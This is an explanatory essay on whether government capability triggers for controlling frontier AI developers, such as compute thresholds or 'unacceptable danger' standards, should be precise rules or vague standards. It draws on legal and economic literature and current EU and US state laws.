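# Precise rules and vague standards in capability triggers for state control of AI developers

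## What a capability trigger is and what it would mean for it to bind

A capability trigger is a condition, set in advance, that permits or obliges a government to take a further step of control over an artificial intelligence (AI) developer once the developer or one of its models meets it. The developers here are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For example, a law might require a company to report any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, or allow a minister to stop the release of a model that can break into well-defended computer networks. A series of triggers, each attached to a heavier measure than the last, forms an escalation ladder.

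An early version of the capability trigger concerned safety precautions more than state power. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) described how a company or a regulator might name a "tripwire capability", such as the ability to spread expertise in weapons of mass destruction, and require costly safeguards only for models that have it. Later that year, Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposed six future capabilities that might deserve such commitments. A trigger for state control has the same if-then structure, but the consequence is state control of the developer instead of required safeguards.

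### The rungs of the ladder

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, predicts that the United States will move in stages from monitoring developers, to giving or withholding permission, to directing their operations, and only then, perhaps, to taking them over. These four stages can be divided further into six.

1. Reporting: the developer tells the state what it is building. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters.
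2. Testing: the state, or a tester it accepts, examines a model before the public gets it. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day process of this kind.
3. Blocking a model: the developer may not release it without permission. The MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before any advanced model comes out.
4. Inspectors on site: government staff work inside the company. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House of Representatives, would put evaluators there to test models even before the company uses them internally.
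5. Operational control: officials direct part of what the company does, for example by deciding which projects get its computing power first.
6. Ownership: the state holds some or all of the company. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 percent public stake in the major AI companies.

The two bills are proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared in early December.

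"State control" on the upper rungs means power over particular decisions: who holds the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), who may use the model, when it goes on general release, and who has the last word when the company and the government disagree. The Cairo Review treats the nationalization debate as really about these powers, with formal seizure as the extreme case. A government can have most of them without owning shares, and shares alone may give it few of them. OpenAI reportedly offered a 5 percent stake, which Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) put at about $42.6 billion, but the size of the stake would not by itself let officials decide anything. Much depends on the rights that come with the shares. The Trump administration, for example, used its special stake in the partnership between Nippon Steel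 and U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

The ladder ranks measures by severity, but governments need not follow that order. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalization tends to begin with equity stakes, subsidies and dependence on public contracts. On this ranking, governments would then begin the most severe measure before taking some of the milder ones.

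### Rules, standards and what lies between

A road law can say "do not exceed 100 km/h" or "drive safely". The speed limit is a rule because lawmakers fix its content before anyone drives, and applying it takes only a finding of fact. "Drive safely" is a standard because its content stays open until an official or court judges a particular piece of driving, weighing the circumstances against a general principle. Officials and courts applying a standard often have discretion, meaning they may lawfully decide either way. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, uses almost the same pair of examples and calls the facts that determine whether a rule applies "triggering facts".

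From 1995 to 1998, Montana policed speeding by reasonableness (Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*), a standard close to "drive safely". Its statute required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper under the conditions", taking into account traffic, brakes, vehicle weight, the road's grade, width and surface, and the view ahead. The Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) describes a ticket issued under this standard in March 1996. A patrol officer followed Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour (137 km/h), on a dry road with hardly any traffic, and ticketed him. The officer considered 85 unreasonable there but offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable.

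The state's Attorney General could not say what speed was legal either. The judges asked him how fast a driver in a sound new car, on a clear day and a dry, quiet road, could go and be sure of obeying the law. He answered that it depended on the place and, in the end, on "an officer's discretion". About 190 officers were on the road, and they had no guidelines on the exact speed that broke the law. The court struck down the speed provision as too vague, and observed that the legislature had listed factors without indicating how to weigh them.

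Proposals for regulating AI show the same contrast. A law that covers every model trained with more than 10^26 operations (elementary calculations) is like the 100 km/h limit, because a developer can calculate the total before training starts. A standard of "unacceptable danger" is like "drive safely". Hashim and colleagues use similar wording in their summary of the SAFE AI Act, under which the Commerce Secretary could block a model that "seems unacceptably dangerous". Two competent people could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model fits that description, without either making a factual mistake.

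Most real laws fall somewhere between pure rules and pure standards. Korobkin points out that a speed limit stays a rule if judges occasionally excuse a driver who is rushing a sick friend to hospital. If they excuse drivers often and unpredictably, it becomes a standard, even though the sign still gives a precise number. A standard can also become a rule. A requirement that landlords provide "habitable" flats is vague, but once courts treat every flat without heating as uninhabitable, that part of the requirement is a rule. A regulator could do the same with "unacceptable danger" by treating one decided case as settling all later cases like it.

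Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that a law is a rule if its content is set before people act and a standard if it is set afterward, however long or detailed the law is. Montana's statute, for example, was a standard even though it was fairly detailed.

Numbers can mislead in the same way. A law against exceeding a safe speed by more than 10 percent contains a number, but drivers can't work out their limit from it without first judging what speed is safe. "More than a one percent chance of causing a thousand deaths" contains two numbers, but no instrument can measure the chance, so somebody has to use judgement to estimate it. A statutory definition may not remove the need for judgement either. The July 2026 text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation for a model's expected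 benefits to outweigh its level of catastrophic risk, which replaces a judgement about what is acceptable with one about whether the benefits outweigh the risk.

### The parts of a trigger

A trigger has several parts, and making one part precise does not make the others precise. The breakdown below covers the speed limit and two simple AI triggers invented for illustration.

| Part | Speed limit | Compute trigger | Danger trigger |
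|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Speed of the car | Operations used in training | Danger from the model |
| Cut-off | 100 km/h | 10^26 | "Unacceptable" |
| Who measures | Police officer with a radar gun | The developer, from its own records | Government or outside testers |
| Who decides | Officer, then a court if the driver objects | A regulator that can audit the records | A minister |
| What follows | A fine | A duty to report | No release |

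The quantity is often a measurable proxy for what lawmakers care about. They count training operations, for example, because models trained with more of them have tended to be more capable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned from Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommends that lawmakers provide ways to change both the metric and the number. A trigger may also combine several quantities. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, compares state laws with a federal draft that would count a company as a "frontier developer" only if its gross revenue exceeds $50 million. Under that draft, a small firm could train a very large model and not be covered.

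Members of Congress disagree about who should measure a model's capabilities. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models directly, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on independent verification organisations. Different people may also do the measuring and the deciding. For example, a laboratory may report that a model broke into a simulated network in seven attempts out of ten, and a minister may then have to decide whether that is a dangerous capability. The determination is the official finding that a model has or has not met the trigger. It adds little to the measurement when the trigger is a count of operations, but it is nearly the whole decision when the trigger is "unacceptable danger".

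### Three senses of "binding"

People who want a binding trigger can mean three different things. They may mean that a developer can predict, before it commits money and staff, whether a model will meet the trigger's condition and what will happen if it does. They may mean that officials must act once a model meets the condition, even if acting is expensive or politically awkward. Or they may mean that officials are forbidden to impose control until a model meets the condition. A company planning a very expensive training run will care most about predictability and the limit on officials. Someone who fears that a government will ignore a dangerous model, perhaps because a foreign rival is close behind, will care about the duty to act.

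A precise number secures none of these by itself. Suppose a statute provides that the Commerce Secretary "may" block any model above 10^26 operations. The developer can tell that its model could be blocked, but not whether it will be, and the Secretary is free to do nothing. Changing "may" to "shall" creates a duty. But if the condition is "unacceptable danger", that duty constrains the Secretary little, because the Secretary also decides whether the danger is unacceptable. Enforcement matters as much as wording, since on Korobkin's account a rule that officials enforce rarely or at random has already become a standard.

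The limit is probably the hardest to secure, as Montana's speed law again shows. After Montana returned to numerical limits, the Montana Legislature's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions* set a daytime maximum of 70 miles per hour on many public highways, but the same section keeps a duty to drive at a "reasonable and prudent" speed even below the maximum. Staying under 70 therefore doesn't guarantee that a driver is within the law, and someone doing 60 on sheet ice may be breaking it.

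For AI, the equivalent of that residual duty is scattered across other statutes. If a developer refuses to cooperate, The Cairo Review predicts that officials will turn to procurement, export controls, security classification and possibly the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that the Biden administration had already used to demand information from developers. A carefully drafted trigger in one act cannot restrain the state if another act allows the same step without one. For the trigger to bind, the law that creates it would have to close those other routes, or at least require officials to meet the same condition before using them.

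Somebody outside the government also has to be able to show when the government has broken its own condition. A court or a legislature can check a count of operations against records. If the test is classified, it is much harder to show that an official wrongly found a model dangerous, or wrongly failed to. A trigger is therefore binding if others can show when the government ignores a model that meets it, or treats it as met when it is not.

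### Why fix the condition beforehand

Without a trigger, a government has to decide whether to intervene when the situation arises. The Cairo Review describes the danger in the United States as a long period of private autonomy that ends in "rushed, legally improvised, and politically contested intervention". Its early example is the temporary restriction of Anthropic's model Fable 5, in which companies and agencies apparently worked out the procedure as they went. Setting the condition in advance lets a developer plan around it and lets opponents argue about it before a crisis. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) also urges governments that restrict advanced AI to publish their criteria and process, because defenders in allied countries need access to the same capabilities that make restriction attractive.

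Some people oppose the stronger forms of state control whatever the trigger. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that both outright ownership and looser "partnerships" would replace competition with political decisions, lead firms to court officials, and give governments influence over speech. He prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. A trigger that limited the state in practice might ease part of that worry, but a vague one would add to it, because firms that couldn't tell where the threshold was would have a strong reason to seek favor with the officials who set it.

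The 2026 calls for nationalization mostly rested on grounds other than a measured capability. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* describes the Sanders proposal, and President Trump's sympathy for it, as a dispute over who owns AI and the wealth it generates. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning OpenAI and Anthropic into national laboratories if they fail financially. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants the state to use the Defense Production Act to take the industry without compensation, and calls this a question of sovereignty.

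A capability trigger would tie state control of an AI developer to what its model can do, or to the best available sign of it. Whether the trigger constrains anyone depends on its criterion, which could be training compute, a test result, an estimate of expected harm or a benchmark that the government keeps secret. Can any such criterion let the developer foresee the outcome, oblige the state to act when the condition is met, and prevent it from acting otherwise?

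## What precision costs and what it buys

The wording of a trigger determines when someone has to work out which models are dangerous. Legislators who write "10^26 operations" have to find out beforehand how training computation relates to danger, and then agree on a number. If they write "unacceptably dangerous" instead, they can skip most of that work, but the officials who apply the phrase have to do it for each model. Kaplow treats the choice as a trade-off: rules usually take more work to create, while standards take more work to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for those who later judge their conduct.

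### The break-even point

The total cost of a law is F + n·a, where F is the cost of writing it, n is the number of times it is applied, and a is the cost of each application. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs 50 to write and 1 to apply, while a standard costs 2 to write and 12 to apply. Their total costs, 50 + n for the rule and 2 + 12n for the standard, are equal at n ≈ 4.4. The standard is therefore cheaper for up to four uses (50 against 54 at four). The rule is cheaper from the fifth use (55 against 62), and its advantage grows by 11 with each further use.

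Which costs matter in choosing between a rule and a standard depends on whether people look up the law before they act. In Kaplow's model, as Posner (1997) summarizes it in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, if nobody does, only disputes matter, and a legislature should choose a standard if writing a rule would cost more than all the court cases it expects. If people take legal advice beforehand, their legal bills count too. If they would look up a rule but not research a standard, the rule has a further advantage, because people who know what the law requires take better precautions. AI developers are few and have plenty of lawyers, so they would probably take advice under either form, though their lawyers would be more likely to have an answer under a rule.

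### Rare takeovers, frequent checks

Governments will seldom take over an AI company, and the usual advice for rare events is to write a standard rather than a rule. Korobkin explains that when disputes are infrequent, the cost of writing a rule is spread over only a few of them. If a trigger mattered only once, the illustrative rule would cost 51 and the standard 14.

But counting only takeovers leaves out most of the work of applying the trigger. Officials have to check a model to find out that it does not meet the trigger, so every model they check counts as a use, including those they then leave alone. Shavell (2012) points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that regulators ordinarily assess compliance whether or not any harm has occurred. Officials must do the same here, because the trigger is supposed to prevent a catastrophe. If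 six developers each produce five models a year that must be checked, n is 30 in the first year, and the total cost is 80 for the rule and 362 for the standard.

That calculation assumes every check under the standard costs 12, which is too much for models that are obviously harmless. Suppose that 26 of the 30 are clear cases costing 1 each and only four need a full inquiry. The standard then costs 2 + 26 + 48 = 76, slightly less than the rule. With five hard cases it costs 87, slightly more. The break-even point is still 4.4, but that is now the number of hard cases, not of all checks. Nobody knows how many hard cases there would be. A small model far behind the leaders may be easy to dismiss, but a takeover trigger is aimed at the most capable models, and showing that one of those is harmless may be expensive.

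Rules also go out of date. Korobkin's example is a safety device that is too expensive to require one year but worth requiring the next, because technology has made it cheaper. A rule about the device needs rewriting, whereas a standard requiring "cost-justified" precautions is right in both years. In the illustration, rewriting the rule every three months would bring its annual cost to 230, still below the standard's 362, but rewriting it every month would bring the cost to 630. A legislature could not rewrite the rule even every three months, though an agency might. So the claim that standards are better for rare events is weaker than it looks for a takeover trigger, but it is wrong only if several hard cases come up before the rule needs replacing.

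Posner doubts that a legislature could do such sums. It would need to know the cost of writing the rule, the cost of enforcing the standard, the price of legal advice, the chance of an accident under each form, and more. If it got all those figures from hearings and studies, it would also learn what the rule should say and might as well write it. This is a fair objection to anyone who offers real numbers for an AI trigger. A legislature that knew how often a test misses a dangerous model, and how much harm each miss would do, would already have most of what it needs to set the cut-off. The point about counting checks still holds because it doesn't depend on particular figures.

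### When mistakes cost more than administration

So far the formula leaves out the cost of wrong answers. A state can take over a company whose model was not dangerous, or leave alone one whose model was. With both errors included, the total becomes

F + n·(a + t·T + m·M),

where t is the chance, for each model checked, of a needless takeover and T is what one costs, while m is the chance of a missed danger and M is its cost.

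Suppose a crude rule leads to a needless takeover in 0.2 percent of checks and a missed danger in 0.1 percent. Suppose also that officials applying a standard halve both rates. The table shows the totals for 30 models, again with illustrative figures.

| Assumption | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Either mistake costs 2,000 | 260 | 452 |
| A missed danger costs 100,000 | 3,200 | 1,922 |
| A missed danger costs 100,000, and officials applying the standard miss one in 0.2 percent of checks | 3,200 | 6,422 |

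When a missed danger and a needless takeover are equally and moderately harmful, the rule is better because it costs less to administer. When a missed danger is fifty times as harmful, accuracy matters far more than administrative cost, and the standard is better because officials make fewer mistakes with it. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) concludes more generally that sensible policymakers choose flexible or intricate formulas where misclassification does great harm. One of its examples is the US Supreme Court's resistance to rigid death penalty statutes, which reflects how grave an error the Court considers a wrongful execution.

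The result reverses in the last row because one assumption changes. Officials who can see a model's test results may still hesitate to order an expensive takeover. When the stakes are high, the better form is therefore whichever produces fewer serious mistakes, and that may not be the standard. Diver notes that vague wording is easy to misinterpret, so a more transparent rule may only replace mistakes in applying the law with mistakes in writing it.

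Unequal stakes also affect where the cut-off should be. If a takeover would avert the whole loss, an official minimizing expected cost should act whenever the chance of danger exceeds T/(T + M). With the figures from the second row, that is 2,000/102,000, or about 2 percent. At that cut-off, about 98 of every 100 borderline takeovers would prove needless, a record that few governments could defend and few investors would tolerate. The problem is much smaller on the lower rungs of an escalation ladder. An unnecessary report places little burden on a developer, so a reporting duty can use a crude numerical threshold that catches many harmless models.

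### What makes a rule precise

Diver breaks precision down into three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have well-defined and widely accepted meanings, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results that its authors wanted. The running example is the retirement of airline pilots. A policymaker wants pilots to stop flying when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements, and considers three ways of putting this into law:

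- No one may fly a commercial airplane after their sixtieth birthday.
- No one may fly a commercial airplane if they pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident".
- No one may fly a commercial airplane if they fall into a disqualifying category in a set of tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and many other measurements.

Everyone understands the birthday rule, but it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some unsafe ones flying. "Unreasonable risk" is close to what the policymaker means, but two examiners could easily disagree about the same pilot. The tables are objective and perhaps accurate, but they are laborious to use. AI triggers take similar forms. A compute threshold resembles the birthday rule, "unacceptable danger" resembles "unreasonable risk", and a long schedule of test scores resembles the tables.

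Fixing a rule or standard tends to move the difficulty elsewhere. If the policymaker exempts fit pilots over 60, someone has to define fitness. "Reasonably healthy" is vague, and a requirement to "press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes" has little to do with flying. Adding a list of relevant factors to "unreasonable risk" helps little unless the law also gives their weights. The Montana Supreme Court faulted the state's speed law for omitting them.

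Diver also suggests a way to measure the three qualities. Researchers would give hypothetical cases to a sample of the people who must use a rule. How often those people agreed with one another would measure transparency, how often they agreed with the rule's drafters would measure congruence, and how long they took would measure accessibility. Diver calls these measures expensive and imperfect. Still, a legislature could learn something about a draft AI trigger by giving several officials the same test reports and comparing their answers.

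The same analysis helps explain why vague triggers are common. Diver observes that policymakers usually write looser criteria for granting licenses than for prohibiting conduct, because a licensing official has to predict how something large and complicated will turn out. Licensing decisions are also relatively infrequent and high-stakes. Permission to release an AI model fits this description well. Diver adds that agreement gets harder as more people write a rule and as their values differ more, so a legislature will tend to choose wording that leaves the disputed part to somebody else. A phrase like "unacceptably dangerous" may therefore reflect the difficulty of assembling a majority more than a judgement that the subject needs flexibility.

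### The wrong answers a rule has to give

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, argues that the misfit between a rule and its purpose is part of what makes it a rule, rather than a drafting fault. A minimum driving age of 16 rests on a generalization about age and responsibility, although some 15-year-olds would drive well and some 17-year-olds drive badly. An official who lets a responsible 15-year-old drive, because the law is meant to ensure responsible driving, is using the age limit only as a rule of thumb. To treat it as a rule, the official must count it as a reason to refuse even in this case, where refusing is the wrong result given the law's purpose.

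The real test of a capability trigger is how officials handle harmless models above the threshold and dangerous models below it. If a minister may waive the trigger whenever a model above the threshold seems safe, and may act against any model below it that seems dangerous, the minister is deciding by how dangerous each model seems, and the threshold constrains nobody.

Making exceptions to a rule may deserve different treatment from extending it to cases it does not cover. Schauer compares a restaurant that has a "no dogs" rule but admits a well-behaved guide dog with one that uses the same rule to keep out bears and pigs. An official who narrows a rule seems to claim less authority than one who extends it, although Schauer warns that this impression depends on whether one thinks it worse for officials to overstep or to hold back. Someone who mainly fears state overreach could accept a minister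 who exempts harmless models above the capability threshold but not one who applies the trigger to models below it, while someone who mainly fears a missed danger would prefer the reverse.

Schauer describes an approach between ignoring a rule and following it blindly, in which officials look for the best decision in each case but count the value of having a rule among the considerations. A minister who took this approach would be slower to set the trigger aside, but would still make the judgement that a binding trigger is supposed to remove, which is whether the reasons for having it are strong enough in that case. Schauer thinks writers often overstate the case for rules as sources of certainty, and concentrates on how rules allocate power. On that view, a precise trigger mainly shifts the decision from the officials who handle a particular model to the people who set the threshold.

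*Problems with Rules* (Sunstein 1995) looks for ways to avoid the problems of both having rules and doing without them. It suggests preferring rules that allocate entitlements and let people bargain over the outcome, but this is little help with a takeover trigger, which is meant to fix an outcome. It also suggests letting officials and citizens legitimately revise a rule and soften it where it is too rigid. This fits AI better, since any number chosen now is likely to become outdated. But revision helps a developer only if it happens openly and before the case in question. If a government changes the threshold after seeing a particular model, it has made a decision about that model, even if it presents the change as a general rule.

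### Large developers and private costs

A regulator often knows less than the company it regulates about what a requirement would cost. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models this problem mathematically, with bank capital requirements as the main example. Extra capital makes the whole banking system safer. Some banks can raise it cheaply and others cannot, but only the bank knows which kind it is. The regulator wants to set a higher requirement for banks with lower costs.

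Under a rule, the regulator has to guess the right capital requirement and set it before the banks act. Under a standard, it tells banks to take "due care", infers their costs from how much capital they raise, and only then decides what to require. Banks that guessed too low must then raise more, at extra expense. This can work well with many small banks, because no single bank can noticeably affect the regulator's conclusion.

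One large bank can exploit the arrangement. Suppose, for illustration, that extra capital is worth 10 to society and would cost this bank 6 if it acted at once but 11 if it had to adjust later. The regulator wants the bank to act at once. If the bank waits, however, the adjustment would cost 11 and bring a benefit of only 10, so the regulator drops the demand, as the bank expected. A rule set at the start would have prevented this.

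AI development is closer to the case of the single bank than to that of many small ones. Suppose a statute allowed the state to step in if a developer's safeguards were not "adequate" for its model's abilities. A leading developer could build the model with light safeguards, then tell officials that adding stronger ones would take a year and hand the lead to a competitor. Officials would have trouble checking that claim, and if it were true they might well back down. Kotowski and colleagues find that a standard can still be the better choice in such conditions when the regulator is very unsure what to require, because what it learns from a large company's behavior can outweigh the harm from some manipulation. Their result also assumes that the regulator enforces rules perfectly, holding even a high-cost bank to the requirement it announced.

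### Promises that a government will want to break

That assumption is a large one, and a separate argument for rules addresses it. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government that makes the best available decision each time can end up with worse results than one that commits to a rule in advance. Their example is a flood plain where nobody should build, because protecting the houses would cost too much. The government announces that it will not build dams there, but once houses exist, protecting them becomes the better choice. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the army engineers then build the dams.

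The formal version has two periods. Let S stand for social welfare, g₁ and g₂ for the government's policy in each period, and x₁ and x₂ for what private people do. People choose x₁ partly on the basis of the g₂ they expect. By the time the second period arrives, x₁ has already happened, so a government that decides afresh considers only the effects of g₂ from then on. A government that fixed g₂ in advance would also take into account

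(∂x₁/∂g₂) · [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The expected policy can affect earlier behavior, and that behavior can affect welfare, both directly and through what people do later. Unless the product of these two effects is zero, deciding afresh gives a different and worse policy.

The result holds even when the government is well informed and, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) stresses, wants exactly what its citizens want. Until 1977, as Fischer wrote in a 1988 survey of monetary policy, discretion seemed at least as good as any rule, because a government with discretion could adopt whatever policy the rule prescribed. Kydland and Prescott replied that such a government could not reproduce the rule's effect on expectations.

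Suppose a government threatens to take control of any developer whose model passes a certain level of capability. By the time a model does, businesses may depend on it and a foreign rival may be about to match it, so the government may prefer to leave the developer alone. Developers who expect this will build the model, just as people build on a flood plain when they expect the government to protect them from floods.

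The danger below the threshold resembles Kydland and Prescott's patent example. Inventors need the promise of a patent before they invest, but once an invention exists, society gains by letting everyone use it immediately. A government that promises to leave developers alone below a threshold will be similarly tempted to take a valuable model after the company has paid for it. Investors who foresee that will invest less. So the argument supports both a duty to act above the threshold and a prohibition on acting below it.

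Precision supports commitment, but commitment does not always require a simple number. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* (2003) distinguishes a rule of "no flood relief, period" from one that lays down in advance different responses to different circumstances. Either rule binds the government. A trigger is binding only if outsiders can tell when the government has broken its word, and precision makes that easier. But even a precise number in a statute is no commitment if the legislature can repeal it in a week. Something has to deter the government from changing course, such as a court that will enforce the old terms or the political damage of rewriting them.

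The usual reply is that fixed rules fail in cases nobody foresaw. A plan can list responses only to circumstances that its drafters thought of, and the two-period model that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences uses to explain the problem contains no uncertainty. Schauer makes a similar point about language: even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may go badly wrong in a situation that its drafters could not have imagined. This is a serious concern for AI, where a new training method could make an old measure of capability worthless within months. But it does not answer the flood-plain problem, because the temptation to back down over a valuable model is foreseeable. A government can commit itself on the matters it can foresee and leave the rest to judgement, perhaps through an escape clause. The difficulty is stopping officials from describing every awkward case as unforeseen.

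### How specific, and who decides

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies the general debate to the regulation of advanced AI. It considers the most specific form each requirement should take and who should specify it, across nine safety practices that include model evaluations and the security of model weights. It recommends starting mainly with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems "safe and secure", under close oversight from regulators and third parties, while governments urgently build up expertise. It concludes that the law should probably become more rule-based over time, and that some requirements could be rules from the start.

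This advice rests on seven assumptions that the chapter sets out openly:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at assessing what companies do than at writing detailed rules.
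- Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

Anyone who disputes these assumptions, Schuett and colleagues say, might prefer a more rules-heavy approach.

Several of these considerations apply poorly to a takeover trigger. The chapter is about safety measures that developers must adopt, where it makes sense to let companies experiment with ways of meeting a broad goal. A takeover trigger determines when the state may or must act, and companies' inventiveness has little bearing on that. Developers may cope with doubt about whether a safety report is good enough, but doubt about whether they will keep control of the company is harder to cope with, and their investors share it. Limited expertise is a problem for both rules and standards, since officials who know too little to write a good rule may also know too little to apply a standard well.

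The advice is still useful if applied to each part of a trigger separately. Testing methods change quickly, so a technical standards body could write the protocols and revise them often, while a regulator assesses whether developers followed them. The regulator could also set the numbers for reporting and testing, where mistakes do little harm. The case for putting the condition in the statute is much stronger for operational control or ownership, even if the condition is cruder as a result, because an agency that can both set the threshold and take over a company could lower the threshold first.

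## Training compute as a trigger

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the *George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares this total to the distance a car has traveled, and the number of operations a chip performs each second to the car's speed. Developers plan the total when they reserve the chips, so they can predict whether a model will cross a compute threshold.

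### Counting the operations

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token during training. It does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, to predict the next token, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

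A model with 400 billion (4×10^11) parameters, trained on 15 trillion (1.5×10^13) tokens, has an estimated training compute of 6 × 4×10^11 × 1.5×10^13 = 3.6×10^25 operations. It is therefore subject to extra duties under the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but not under California's threshold of 10^26.

An auditor can also estimate the total from the hardware. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), and each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second but runs at 40 percent of capacity. The total is 10^4 × 10^15 × 7.8×10^6 × 0.4, or about 3.1×10^25 operations. This second method matters for a binding trigger because it relies on different records, such as cloud invoices and electricity bills, which a developer that understated the size of its model would also have to explain.

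The formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many recent models is only part of the total. If the model above had 2×10^12 parameters but used 4×10^11 for each token, its training compute would still be 3.6×10^25 operations. Putting the full parameter count into the formula would give 1.8×10^26 and place the model above both thresholds. Chips can also calculate with more or less precise numbers, and less precise operations are faster and cheaper. A threshold that counts every operation alike treats two training runs with the same number of operations as equal, even if one used much less precise arithmetic.

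### What goes into the total

The formula covers a single training run, and developing a model involves a good deal more than that. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. That leaves at least five things for lawmakers to decide:

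- **Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.** After pre-training, developers train the model further on particular tasks, often by rewarding good answers. This can take a lot of computation or very little.
- **Synthetic data.** A developer may use one model to write training text for another. The first model's calculations do not appear in the formula for the second.
- **Distillation.** A small model can learn from the outputs of a large one and acquire much of its ability. The small model's own training may be cheap because the expensive part happened earlier, perhaps at a different company.
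- **Discarded runs.** Developers do test runs and abandon some designs. The lessons go into the final model, but the operations usually stay out of the count.
- **Computation at the time of use.** A finished model can often solve harder problems if it is allowed to work on them longer, or to make several attempts and keep the best. None of that is training.

These gaps mattered less when the EU drafted its AI Act. Pre-training then took up 90 to 99 percent of all training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. Epoch finds that developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and training in step-by-step reasoning, which can use significant compute and often fall outside the legal definitions. Even methods that use little compute can have large effects. *The role of compute thresholds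 for AI governance* cites research in which many improvements made after pre-training raised performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. If so, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26 without its developer breaking any reporting rule.

A rule that counts all the compute used to develop a model still needs a method for allocating compute shared by several models. Suppose a developer uses 5×10^25 operations to generate synthetic data and trains four models on it. A regulator could count the full amount toward each model, divide it equally among the four, or count it only toward the first. Each method is precise once written down, but until then two honest accountants could report different totals for the same model.

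### Where legislators have drawn the line

The main compute thresholds differ in what they count as well as in their numbers.

| Law or order | Line | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | All work meant to improve the model before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data and fine-tuning |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
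| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10^26, with compute costing over $100 million | Training, with a separate test for models distilled from a covered model at a compute cost over $5 million |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10^26 | Training, with fine-tuning above 3×10^25 creating a new covered model |
| President Biden's 2023 order (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training |

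Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois has since followed, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A draft bill that Anthropic proposed in 2026 reportedly uses the lower figure of 10^25. None of the three state laws provides for anything like a state takeover when a developer crosses its compute threshold. In the EU, crossing the threshold creates only a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which its developer may try to rebut.

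SB 53 shows that even a simple numerical threshold can require careful drafting. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out the three definitions the law depends on. A "frontier model" is a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained or begun to train such a model, and has used or intends to use that much computing power on it. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

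The word "intends" brings a developer under the law before its model passes the compute threshold, which is useful if officials want to know about a training run while it is under way. It also means that applying the law requires judging the developer's state of mind as well as counting operations. The second definition protects people who adapt other companies' models. If a start-up uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune an open model that took 2×10^26 to train, the result may well be a frontier model, because the count includes the original run, but the start-up itself has used far too little computing power to be a frontier developer.

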